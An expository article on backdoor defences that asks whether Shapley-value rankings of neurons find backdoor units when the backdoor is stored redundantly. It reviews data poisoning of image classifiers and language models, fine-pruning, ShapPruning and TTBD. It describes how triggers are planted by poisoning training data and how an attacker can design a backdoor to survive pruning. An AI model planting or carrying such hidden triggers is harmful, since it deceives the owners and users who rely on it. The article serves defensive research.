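# Can Shapley Values Locate Backdoor Neurons When the Backdoor Is Encoded Redundantly?

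## Backdoors, pruning and what it means to locate a neuron

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that makes the network give an attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. One family of defences tries to repair such networks by finding the neurons that carry the hidden behaviour and deleting them. Some of these defences pick the neurons by Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among the participants. But a network can hold the same behaviour in several places, and it is not obvious how Shapley values divide credit among neurons that duplicate one another, or whether those neurons still rank highest.

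### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. If an attacker adds examples that carry both the trigger and a false label, the network also learns to associate the trigger with that label.

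Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed limits. The resulting network read 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On ordinary pictures its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, which is not a gap that would alarm a buyer. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

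Language models can be backdoored in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and to keep to the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to whatever the user suggested. When a user suggests Quito, the trained model still answers Lima, unless "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito.

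Poisoning a tiny fraction of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents made up of normal text, then the trigger, then random words. A hundred such documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

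A backdoor attack is measured by its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, and by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00, and a stealthy one leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. An attacker needs the backdoor to be stealthy as well as working, because an owner would notice if the model stopped working on ordinary inputs.

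ASR can include behaviour that the backdoor did not cause. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, leave out test images that already belong to the attacker's target class, because a clean network would also give them the target label. The behaviour may also occur without the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models. One of them, with 12 billion parameters, complied with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent. The trigger therefore accounts for 34 percentage points, and a defence that removed only the backdoor could not bring the figure below 45%.

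### Units, ablation and pruning

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, the ReLU, outputs zero if the sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum unchanged. A neuron is dormant on an input if its output is zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the picture, so it is natural to delete a whole filter at a time. A "unit" is a neuron or a filter, whichever the defence scores and prunes. A trigger unit is one that carries the trigger's effect towards the attacker's output.

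The choice of unit changes the size of the search. In language models of a few billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 large components per model, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual neurons. The large components were attention heads, which move information between words, and the blocks of neurons between them. The choice of unit also changes what counts as duplication. Two neurons in one block that do the same job are duplicates if the unit is the neuron, but parts of a single unit if the unit is the block.

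Ablation means switching a unit off to see what the network does without it. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes three main ways to do this: replacing the unit's output with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input. Setting the output to zero is simplest, but it can push the network into a state that never arises naturally and so add noise to the measurement. For trigger units, the choice of data also matters. A neuron that fires only on the trigger has an average near zero on clean data, so the first two methods give nearly the same result. If the average is taken over triggered data instead, the "ablated" neuron keeps firing at full strength.

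Pruning permanently disables a neuron to repair the network, not to test what the neuron does. Wu and Wang, for instance, set a pruned neuron's incoming weights to zero but keep its bias, to avoid needlessly reducing clean accuracy.

### Fine-pruning and the idea of backdoor neurons

Gu and colleagues had already found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that fired if and only if the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the other neurons. To test whether these three groups affected the network's output, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by ten in a copy of the network that they had retrained on Swedish signs. In this copy, the leftover backdoor merely lowered accuracy whenever the sticker appeared. Strengthening the neurons cut accuracy on stickered signs from 61.6% to 49.7%, but accuracy on clean signs only from 74.9%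 to 71.3%.

A year later, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed a defence in *Fine-Pruning*. They called such units "backdoor neurons" and reasoned that if these neurons are dormant on clean inputs, a defender could find them without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average output, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average, until accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network by briefly training it on clean data.

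Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoored networks, pruning only the last convolutional layer and stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Pruning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% on face recognition, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. With fine-tuning added, the ASR fell to 0%, 2% and 29%, respectively. The traffic-sign figures are not quite comparable with the others, because that attack aimed for any wrong answer rather than a chosen one, and its ASR is measured as the proportional loss of accuracy.

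These are good results, but they are weaker evidence about where the backdoor is than they first appear. The ASR hardly changed until the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, and then it fell sharply. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute the delay to idle neurons, which respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs and so are pruned first. But the curve would look the same if many neurons carried the trigger and the attack kept working until the last few were pruned, so the curve alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

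The same paper also presents an attack designed to defeat its own pruning step. The attacker prunes the dormant neurons first, trains the backdoor into the ones that remain, and then restores the dormant ones as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs now use the same neurons. By the time pruning had reduced the ASR on the face network, clean accuracy was below 23%. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 0% in that case, because retraining on clean data alters the neurons that clean data activates.

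Fine-pruning did less well in later tests. Wu and Wang reran it on a standard image classifier, using 500 clean images. It lowered the ASR of a BadNets-style trigger from 99.97% to 5.34%, but the ASR of Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the picture, was still 65.39% after fine-pruning.

### Redundant encoding

A toy network has three trigger units. On every triggered input, the correct class starts 6 points ahead of the attacker's class, and each active trigger unit adds a fixed number of points to the attacker's class. The network outputs the class with the higher score, so the result depends on how many points each unit adds.

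| Trigger units active | Push of 10 each | Push of 4 each | Push of 2.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30: attack works | 12: attack works | 7.5: attack works |
| 2 | 20: attack works | 8: attack works | 5: attack fails |
| 1 | 10: attack works | 4: attack fails | 2.5: attack fails |
| 0 | 0: attack fails | 0: attack fails | 0: attack fails |

With a push of 10, any one of the three units is enough for the backdoor to work, so the ASR stays at 100% even if a defender removes two of them. With a push of 2.5, the backdoor needs all three, and removing any one brings the ASR to zero. The two networks behave identically when intact.

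An encoding is redundant if the backdoor still works after some of its trigger units are removed. The encoding in the middle column is therefore redundant too, but only by one unit. Trigger units are copies if they can replace one another, like the three in the "push of 10" column. In a real network, the correct class's lead varies from input to input, so the ASR would fall gradually as units are removed instead of dropping in one step, but the same reasoning applies.

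*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares the two extremes to an OR gate, where any one input is enough to produce the output, and an AND gate, where all of them are needed. It argues that the prevailing methods for tracing a behaviour through a network cannot fully recover an OR gate. Switching off any one of three copies leaves the output unchanged, so a naive method that tests units one at a time makes each look irrelevant. The toy network provides no evidence about how often real backdoors resemble the OR gate, which is an empirical question.

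### Three tests for "locating" a neuron

The claim that a method "locates" the backdoor neurons can mean quite different things. Suppose the method ranks all units by score, and the defender prunes from the top of the list.

- The ranking test asks whether all trigger units score above all other units.
- The removal test asks whether pruning the top of the list ends the backdoor, in the sense that the ASR falls to whatever it would be without a trigger.
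- The selectivity test asks whether clean accuracy survives that pruning.

A method can pass the ranking test and fail the removal test, or the reverse. In the toy network with a push of 10, a method that puts the three copies in the top three places passes the ranking test. If the defender can delete only two units, though, the third copy keeps the backdoor working and the method fails the removal test. With a push of 2.5, a poor method that ranks one trigger unit first and the other two near the bottom fails the ranking test, yet deleting the first unit ends the attack. So a bad list can give a good removal result if the encoding is fragile. Redundancy rules this out, because a defender who finds only two of the three copies achieves nothing measurable.

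Selectivity can fail even when the removal test succeeds. Suppose the three copies all take input from a shared unit, an earlier edge detector that ordinary classification also needs. Pruning that unit disables all three copies, so the removal test is passed, but the network can no longer classify ordinary inputs.

The tests also give different results for fine-pruning in real networks. On the original face-recognition attack, the pruning step passed the removal test, reducing the ASR to 0%, and the selectivity test, lowering clean accuracy by about 4%. If Liu and colleagues are right about the idle neurons, it failed the ranking test, because most of the neurons at the top of its list had nothing to do with the trigger. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning alone could not remove the backdoor without destroying the classifier.

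In language models, too, pruning can damage general ability about as much as it weakens the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues applied general-purpose pruning to their backdoored models and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. For a backdoor that makes a model's tone hostile, deleting half of the attention heads or neuron blocks cut the ASR from 46% to about 26% and the exam score from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing earns 0.25 on a four-option exam, so the margin over guessing shrank by some 42%, almost exactly the same proportion as the ASR. The ASR of a backdoor that switches off refusals fell faster than general ability, from about 21% to 10% or 7%, but the exam score dropped by a similar amount to before. When they pruned 90%, the exam score fell to chance and the ASR of the hostile-tone backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, though it is hard to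 know what an ASR means in a model that damaged.

The removal test also needs a control, because deleting enough of any network will disable everything it does, including the backdoor. Li and Subramani compare each ablation with a random one of the same size and mix of component types. They identified the components responsible for each of six ordinary tasks, none involving backdoors, and found that ablating them usually hurt the task. But with one of their two scoring methods, ablating the components of *other* tasks hurt it nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Sets of individual neurons were far more specific to their task. A set of units can therefore look causally important in a removal test without being specific to the behaviour the defender wants to remove.

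## The Shapley value of a neuron

Defenders cannot test the removal of every possible set of units, so pruning defences score each unit and prune in order of score. One such score is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to let people judge in advance what playing a game would be worth to them. Three axioms determine the value uniquely. According to *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, this axiomatic basis is one reason the value is popular in machine learning.

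### Units as players

A cooperative game consists of a set N of players and a function v that gives the payoff of every subset S of the players, called a coalition. A network can be treated as a game in which the units are the players and v(S) is the network's score when the units in S are active and all the others are ablated. The score can be accuracy, ASR or anything else a defender can measure.

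The 1953 paper lists three assumptions that it inherits from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games: payoffs are objective and transferable between players, games are cooperative, and v represents the game adequately. The first two cause no trouble here, because neurons do not own payoffs or decide whether to cooperate. The third needs more care, because a network does not come with a function v. The defender has to define one by choosing a score, a set of test inputs and a method of ablation. Defenders who choose differently are analysing different games, and may rank the same network's neurons differently.

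*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which brought this approach to large networks, ablates a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. The network is not retrained afterward, because retraining it for every coalition would take far too much compute. So v(S) measures how well the damaged network performs, not how well the units in S could do the job if the network were retrained.

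### The formula

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives the definition that is easiest to calculate with. Put the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and let them join one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when that player joins those already present. The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all orders:

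φᵢ = average over all n! orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of players and P is the set of players who come before i.

In a variant of the earlier toy network, three trigger units, A, B and C, add 6, 5 and 2 points respectively to the attacker's class. The correct class's lead is spread evenly between 0 and 10 points across the triggered inputs, so each added point flips another 10% of the inputs to the attacker's class, until the ASR reaches 100%. The ASR is 60% with A alone, 50% with B alone and 20% with C alone. It is 80% with A and C, 70% with B and C, and 100% with A and B, whose combined 11 points exceed the largest lead. It is also 100% with all three units and zero with none.

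| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| **Average** | **48.3** | **38.3** | **13.3** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and before rounding they add up to exactly 100. The leave-one-out scores, which measure how much ASR falls when one unit is removed from the intact network, are 30, 20 and 0 for A, B and C. By that measure C contributes nothing, because A and B give the same ASR without it.

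A second version of the formula replaces orders with subsets:

φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over all S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (number of sets of size |S| that leave out i)

The two versions agree because in a random order unit i is equally likely to be in any position, and for a given position every possible set of predecessors is equally likely. Unit C contributes 20 when it joins no other units, 20 when it joins only A, 20 when it joins only B and 0 when it joins both. Its average contributions to coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 20, 20 and 0, and their mean is 13.3, as in the table.

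The subset form also shows that the leave-one-out score has little weight in a Shapley value. That score is a unit's marginal contribution to the coalition of all other units, and its weight in the average is 1/n, or about 0.006% in a network with 17,216 units.

### The four axioms

Shapley listed three axioms, because his version of efficiency also covers players who contribute nothing. Most machine-learning papers use a separate axiom for that case, as does the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022).

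**Efficiency** means that the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the payoff of the intact network minus the payoff with every unit ablated. This holds because the units' contributions sum to that difference in whatever order the units are added. Rozemberczki and colleagues define games so that v(∅) is zero, and Ghorbani and Zou write that the credits sum to v(N). A zero payoff for the empty set makes sense when the players are people, since a company with no staff earns nothing.

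But a network with no working units still produces an output. If every path from the image to the output runs through an ablated unit, the network gives every image the same class. When the payoff is ASR and that class is the attacker's target, v(∅) is 100%. For a perfect backdoor v(N) is also 100%, so the scores add up to zero, and any positive scores must be offset by negative ones. Ghorbani and Zou's results suggest that damaged networks behave like this. On a set of face photographs split 40 to 60 between two classes, accuracy dropped sharply from 60% to 40% as they removed filters, as would happen if the network gave every face one label and then switched to the other. A defender can check for the problem by ablating all the units once and seeing which class the network outputs.

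**Symmetry** means that two units get equal credit if swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's payoff. Trained neurons are rarely exactly interchangeable, but the formula also gives similar credit to units that are nearly so. If swapping two units never changes the ASR by more than one percentage point, their Shapley values differ by at most one point.

The **null player** axiom gives zero credit to a unit that never changes the payoff, whichever other units are active. Ghorbani and Zou's example is a neuron whose weights are all zero. Shapley values have an advantage over ranking by dormancy because they would also give zero credit to the idle neurons that filled the top of the fine-pruning list, as long as those neurons stay dormant when other units are ablated.

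**Additivity** means that if v is the sum of two scores, each unit's credit under v is the sum of its credits under the two scores. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of hospitals that can't share their patients' data. Each hospital can compute the credits on its own cases, and someone can then add them up. ASR is an average over inputs, so a unit's credit for the ASR is the average of its credits on the individual inputs. The units' own effects don't have to add up. In the toy network, A and B together win 100% of the inputs, not the 110% that their separate effects sum to.

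Other rules satisfy some of these axioms but not all. Dividing the payoff equally among all units satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but it also gives credit to null players. Leave-one-out scores satisfy every axiom except efficiency, because in the toy network they add up to 50 when there are 100 points to divide. Efficiency is therefore the only axiom that distinguishes the Shapley value from leave-one-out scores, and it is the reason C gets any credit under the Shapley value.

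### Why only one formula fits

Ghorbani and Zou prove uniqueness by adapting Shapley's original argument, which starts with simple games. For any set R of units, let the game w_R have value 1 if every unit in R is active and 0 otherwise. The axioms fully determine how to divide this value. Units outside R get nothing because they never affect the value. Units in R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|R|, where |R| is the number of units in R.

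The second step is to write any game as a weighted sum of these simple ones. The weight of R is its payoff v(R) minus the weights of all the smaller sets inside it. In the toy network, the weights of A, B and C alone are 60, 50 and 20. A and B together have a payoff of 100, but their separate weights add up to 110, so the weight of that pair is −10. The other two pairs have weight zero. The payoff of all three is 100, while the weights so far add up to 120, so the weight of the full set is −20.

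Additivity means that we can add up each unit's credits from the simple games. Unit A gets its own 60, half of the −10 and a third of the −20, which makes 48.3. Unit B gets 50 − 5 − 6.7, or 38.3, and unit C gets 20 − 6.7, or 13.3. These values match the table of orders. The negative weights measure overlap, where several units could win the same inputs, and the axioms require each negative weight to be split equally among the units involved.

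The proof depends on accepting all the axioms at once. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists three axioms and notes that, for any two of them, another rule satisfies both and breaks the third. Critics most often question additivity. Endriss (2025), in the lecture slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, calls the justifications for three of the four axioms convincing but accepts that some people may disagree with additivity. *Feature Importance* objects more strongly that when variables interact, there is no clear reason to expect their importance to be additive. For ASR the axiom seems harmless, because ASR is already measured by averaging over inputs.

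### What Neuron Shapley found

Earlier researchers had computed Shapley values of neurons to prune fairly small models. Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to all 17,216 filters before the output layer of Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The number of possible coalitions of these filters has 5,183 digits, so they estimated the values from randomly sampled orders.

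When Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy as the payoff, they found that the network depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference. They also tried neuron conductance, a score based on gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in a neuron). Ranking filters by conductance, they had to remove twice as many to reduce the network to random guessing.

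They then looked for filters that the network uses to recognise a single class. The payoff was the share of that class's images that the network recognised, and they present results for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. Removing the 40 filters with the highest Shapley values largely destroyed the network's ability to recognise the class but left overall accuracy intact. Removing filters chosen by leave-one-out score, size of weights or strength of response reduced recognition of the class less.

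That is evidence for Shapley values over leave-one-out, but it is limited. Ghorbani and Zou tested each class on 25 images, so a single image changes the result by four percentage points. The selectivity also came partly from the method, because they first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Duplicate filters might explain why leave-one-out did worse, but Ghorbani and Zou did not check for them.

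Ghorbani and Zou's experiment on adversarial examples comes closest to the backdoor problem. An adversarial example is an image with small, carefully calculated changes that make a network misclassify it. The attacker exploits weaknesses the network already has and doesn't need to tamper with the training data. Ghorbani and Zou altered each image so that the network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, and used the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images as the payoff. Because Shapley values are additive, each filter's score is its credit for the attack minus its credit for accuracy on clean images, so filters that ordinary classification needs get lower scores.

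Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and clean accuracy from 74% to 67%. Ranking the filters by conductance instead meant removing 20 to get the same effect on the attack, which left clean accuracy at 53.2%. The Shapley ranking therefore passed the removal test and did reasonably well on the selectivity test. The ranking test does not apply, because there is no independent list of the filters responsible. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can calculate new changes that work on the repaired network. This is a serious weakness against adversarial examples, but it matters less for a backdoor, because the attacker normally fixes the trigger before the defender starts pruning.

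Shapley values can also be negative, which helps identify filters to remove when repairing a network. In a smaller network that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a demographically balanced test set. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% on black women's faces and from 84.9% to 91.7% on the whole test set.

More recent work applies the idea to larger parts of language models. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats whole layers as players, and the payoff is how well the model predicts text. *SHAPE* (2026) scores "experts", the blocks that some models switch on selectively for each word, and says that Shapley-based methods capture redundancy better than rankings by weight size. Both methods aim to make models smaller by deleting the lowest-scoring parts, whereas a backdoor defence deletes the highest-scoring ones.

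### From fair division to location

Shapley called the result a "fair division", and his examples involve people with something to trade. In one, two traders each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each, even though one right glove will go unused. Under pure competition the right gloves would be worth nothing. Shapley defends the 17 cents as credit for bargaining power, since the owners of surplus gloves could band together and hold some back to raise the price. This argument is sensible for traders, but it doesn't apply to filters because they don't bargain.

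A defender instead wants to know what the network will do once certain units are removed. The four axioms constrain only how credit for the intact network is divided, and they do so by taking every coalition into account. *Feature Importance* objects that it is unclear why a measure of importance should refer to all submodels, and this objection is fairly strong for pruning. Because a unit is equally likely to join at any position, about half the weight in its Shapley value comes from coalitions in which less than half the network is active, and no defender would keep a network pruned that heavily.

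The axioms also concern the credit each neuron gets, whereas pruning requires choosing a set of neurons. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many methods of explaining models, considers methods that output a best set directly. It finds counterparts of the symmetry and null player axioms for these methods, but none for efficiency or additivity, and the counterparts don't single out one method. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the neurons with the highest Shapley values are the best set to prune.

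A small example shows how the ranking can fail. Suppose a trigger's signal has to pass through two layers. Either A or B can carry it through the first layer, and either C or D through the second. All four units play the same role in the game, so each has a Shapley value of 25. Pruning A and B ends the attack, but pruning A and C does nothing, because the signal still gets through B and D. Now suppose that A and C are in the first layer, and B and D in the second. All four scores are still 25, but pruning A and C now ends the attack, and pruning A and B does nothing. A defender who can delete only two units therefore can't tell from the scores alone which pair to prune.

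This is an instance of a general problem. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for training data, where the players are training examples and the payoff is the accuracy of a model trained on them. A game with n players has 2ⁿ payoffs, and the Shapley formula compresses them into n credits. With four players and v(∅) fixed at zero, there are 11 independent ways to change the payoffs without changing any credit. Games with different best subsets can therefore have identical Shapley values. In practice, picking the examples with the highest values can select many near-duplicates, because similar examples have similar values.

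Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, had already shown that selection by Shapley value can be no better than random if the payoff function is unrestricted. They also showed that such selection is optimal when each player has a fixed weight and the payoff depends only on the coalition's total weight and never falls as that total rises.

The toy network with pushes of 6, 5 and 2 is such a game. A unit with a larger push never has a lower Shapley value, so a defender who deletes units from the top of the ranking removes as much push as possible with each deletion. The method therefore works when the trigger units all add their pushes directly to the attacker's class. The two-layer network does not meet this condition, because A's effect depends on whether B is present, and neither has any effect without C or D.

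Tian and colleagues add that payoffs in machine learning come from real models and data rather than being arbitrary, so the worst case need not be typical. Selection by Shapley value works well on some data tasks. Ghorbani and Zou's results for neurons are also encouraging, but the weaknesses they removed from Inception-v3 had arisen in ordinary training, whereas an attacker can influence how the network encodes a backdoor.

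## Pruning defences that rank neurons by Shapley value

The obvious payoff function for a backdoor is the ASR. But measuring the ASR requires triggered inputs, and a defender who has just downloaded a suspicious network doesn't know the trigger. The published defences work around this problem in different ways. They also modify the Shapley value, sometimes so much that the axioms no longer apply.

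### Reconstructing the trigger

*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) brought Shapley values into backdoor defence with a method named ShapPruning. The defender has the network and one clean image per class, and starts by reconstructing the trigger from the network.

The reconstruction treats a trigger as a pattern T and a mask M, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of the image:

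triggered image = (1 − M) × image + M × T

For each class in turn, the defender adjusts M and T to minimise the network's error in assigning the triggered images to that class, plus a penalty proportional to the mask's total size. A big enough patch can push any image into any class, but the attacker's target class should need a much smaller mask than the others because the backdoor provides a shortcut to it. The idea comes from an earlier defence, Neural Cleanse.

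The defender then decides whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 70, 75, 80, 84, 90, 95, 100, 110 and 400. The median is 87. ShapPruning uses only the masks below the median, because a reconstruction sometimes fails and leaves a huge mask, like the 400, which would cause a false alarm. The five smaller masks lie 75, 17, 12, 7 and 3 below the median, and the median of these distances is 12. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives an estimated standard deviation of 17.8, so the smallest mask is 4.2 standard deviations below the median. This exceeds the 95% confidence cut-off of 1.96, so the defender concludes that the network has a backdoor and that the class with the smallest mask is its target.

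### Scoring and pruning

The defender now adds the reconstructed trigger to the clean images and uses the ASR on these images as the payoff. ShapPruning estimates each unit's Shapley value from 50 orderings, with some shortcuts. It then prunes the highest-ranked units first and fine-tunes the remaining network on the few clean images. On a network for German traffic signs, scoring the units took about ten minutes and reconstructing the trigger took about eleven.

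Guan and colleagues tested ShapPruning on ten backdoored networks of two common designs, VGG and ResNet, using five attacks. The trigger is a coloured square in BadNets and a pair of glasses in Physical Key. The Trojan attack computes a pattern to suit the network, while Input-Aware and WaNet alter every image differently. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ShapPruning cut the ASR of a BadNets trigger from 99.57% to 0.06%, while clean accuracy went from 86.05% to 85.63%. The ASR ended below 1% on all ten networks. Clean accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on only three of them, and the largest loss was 2.9 points.

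ShapPruning needed to prune only about 1% of the neurons to achieve this, while Fine-pruning needed to prune about 25%. Fine-tuning probably contributed little to ShapPruning's result, because ten images are not much to learn from. Neural Cleanse, which relies on retraining, left an ASR of 46.32% on CIFAR10 with the same ten images.

The comparison favours ShapPruning a little, since its rivals were designed for defenders with far more data. Fine-pruning's clean accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 35.39%, probably as much because of the shortage of images as because of a bad ranking. A defender can also find a short list of neurons without Shapley values. *Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2025) describes a defence that also prunes only about 1% of neurons, choosing them by how differently they respond to generated pairs of inputs.

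### Copies that the reconstruction misses

ShapPruning scores units by their effect on the reconstructed trigger, which differs from the attacker's. Guan and colleagues found that their reconstructions were in roughly the right place but had the wrong shape and colour. The reconstructions were also smaller than the original triggers because of the penalty on the mask.

When a backdoor has redundant copies, a reconstructed trigger that differs from the real one could cause a defender to miss some of them. Take a simplified network with two copies, A and B, either of which is enough for the attack. The real trigger is a square with a yellow half, which activates A, and a blue half, which activates B. The yellow half works by itself and needs a smaller mask than the whole square, so the reconstruction may well contain nothing else. In that case, B never fires on the reconstructed trigger, whichever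 other units are active, so it is a null player with a Shapley value of 0, and A gets all 100 points. Pruning A reduces the ASR on the reconstructed trigger to zero, so the defence appears completely successful, but the ASR on the real trigger is still 100% because B remains.

The problem disappears if both copies respond to the same pixels, because any pattern that activates one will activate the other. ShapPruning, as published, reconstructs a trigger only once, but a defender could do so again after pruning, and in this example the second attempt would find the blue half.

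They measured how much the mismatch weakens the defence by running the same defence with the attacker's original trigger. The table shows one network for each attack.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after, reconstructed trigger | ASR after, original trigger | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy after, reconstructed trigger | Accuracy after, original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (CIFAR10) | 99.57% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 86.05% | 85.63% | 85.66% |
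| Trojan | 92.06% | 0.98% | 0.64% | 97.08% | 96.03% | 96.44% |
| Physical Key | 100.00% | 0.60% | 0.08% | 98.39% | 95.94% | 97.26% |
| Input-Aware | 99.37% | 0.15% | 0.24% | 99.41% | 99.29% | 99.35% |
| WaNet | 98.10% | 0.93% | 0.32% | 98.21% | 97.54% | 97.73% |

Using the reconstructed trigger instead of the original did very little harm. Across all ten networks, the average attack success rate after the defence was 0.45% with the reconstructed trigger and 0.29% with the original. Clean accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points lower on average with the reconstructed trigger, and 1.3 points lower against the glasses trigger.

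The results for Input-Aware and WaNet are the most surprising, because no single pattern can match a trigger that differs from image to image. Guan and colleagues conclude that even these attacks depend on a small number of sensitive neurons. This is plausible and would explain why a crude imitation of the trigger is enough. But nobody knows whether any of the ten networks contained copies of the backdoor that respond to different parts of a trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that a reconstructed trigger would activate every copy.

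### Two rankings and no clean images

ShapPruning also has a version for defenders who have no images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the signals that passed through them in training. For each class, the defender generates images that reproduce these statistics and that the network confidently assigns to that class. Poisoned images are a small part of the training data, so they should have little effect on the stored statistics.

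These artificial images are imperfect, and Guan and colleagues found that pruning with them reduced clean accuracy more. They therefore introduced a "mixture mode", which calculates two Shapley values for every unit, one with ASR as the payoff and one with accuracy. The defender prunes units that rank near the top for ASR and near the bottom for accuracy, which spares units that also contribute to ordinary classification.

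The mixture mode reduced the ASR on CIFAR10 from 100% to 0.90% and clean accuracy from 86.51% to 83.04%. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, the ASR fell from 99.98% to 0.89% and accuracy from 62.08% to 59.51%. (The fine-pruning results for CIFAR100 match those for CIFAR10 in the main experiment to the second decimal, so one pair is probably a copying error.)

Against the Trojan attack, the mixture mode with no real images reduced the ASR to 0.14%, compared with 0.98% for the plain version with one image per class, and kept slightly higher accuracy. This result comes from a single network, but it suggests that the second ranking is useful even when the defender has images.

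### Waiting for the attacker

A defender can avoid reconstructing the trigger by waiting until somebody uses the backdoor. In *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He assume that a deployed network receives a batch of 100 unlabelled images, and that ten of them carry the trigger but the defender doesn't know which.

The defence, Test-Time Backdoor Defense (TTBD), first looks for the triggered images. For each image, it prunes units that respond strongly to that image but have low Shapley values for the whole batch, then counts how many predictions in the batch change. If the image carries the trigger, the pruning removes trigger units, so predictions on the other triggered images also change. TTBD therefore treats the six images with the highest counts as triggered.

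It then estimates two Shapley values per unit from 40 orderings, one for ASR on the six suspect images and one for accuracy on the whole batch, and prunes the units that are high on the first and low on the second. Since there are no labels, it measures accuracy against the network's original predictions. For the ten triggered images, those predictions are the attacker's output, so trigger units also receive a little credit for accuracy. With only six suspect images, the ASR can change only in steps of about 17 percentage points.

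Even so, the method works well. On a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, TTBD reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 88.18% to 2.32%, and clean accuracy from 92.31% to 89.67%. Fine-pruning left an average ASR of 66.09%, even though it used 5% of the clean training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, TTBD lowered the ASR from 99.01% to 2.11%, but accuracy fell by more, from 54.31% to 50.12%. Guan, Liang and He attribute the larger loss to the lack of fine-tuning, and say that networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet have fewer redundant neurons. Because TTBD never fine-tunes, pruning alone must account for the fall in ASR, so these results are cleaner evidence about the ranking than ShapPruning's.

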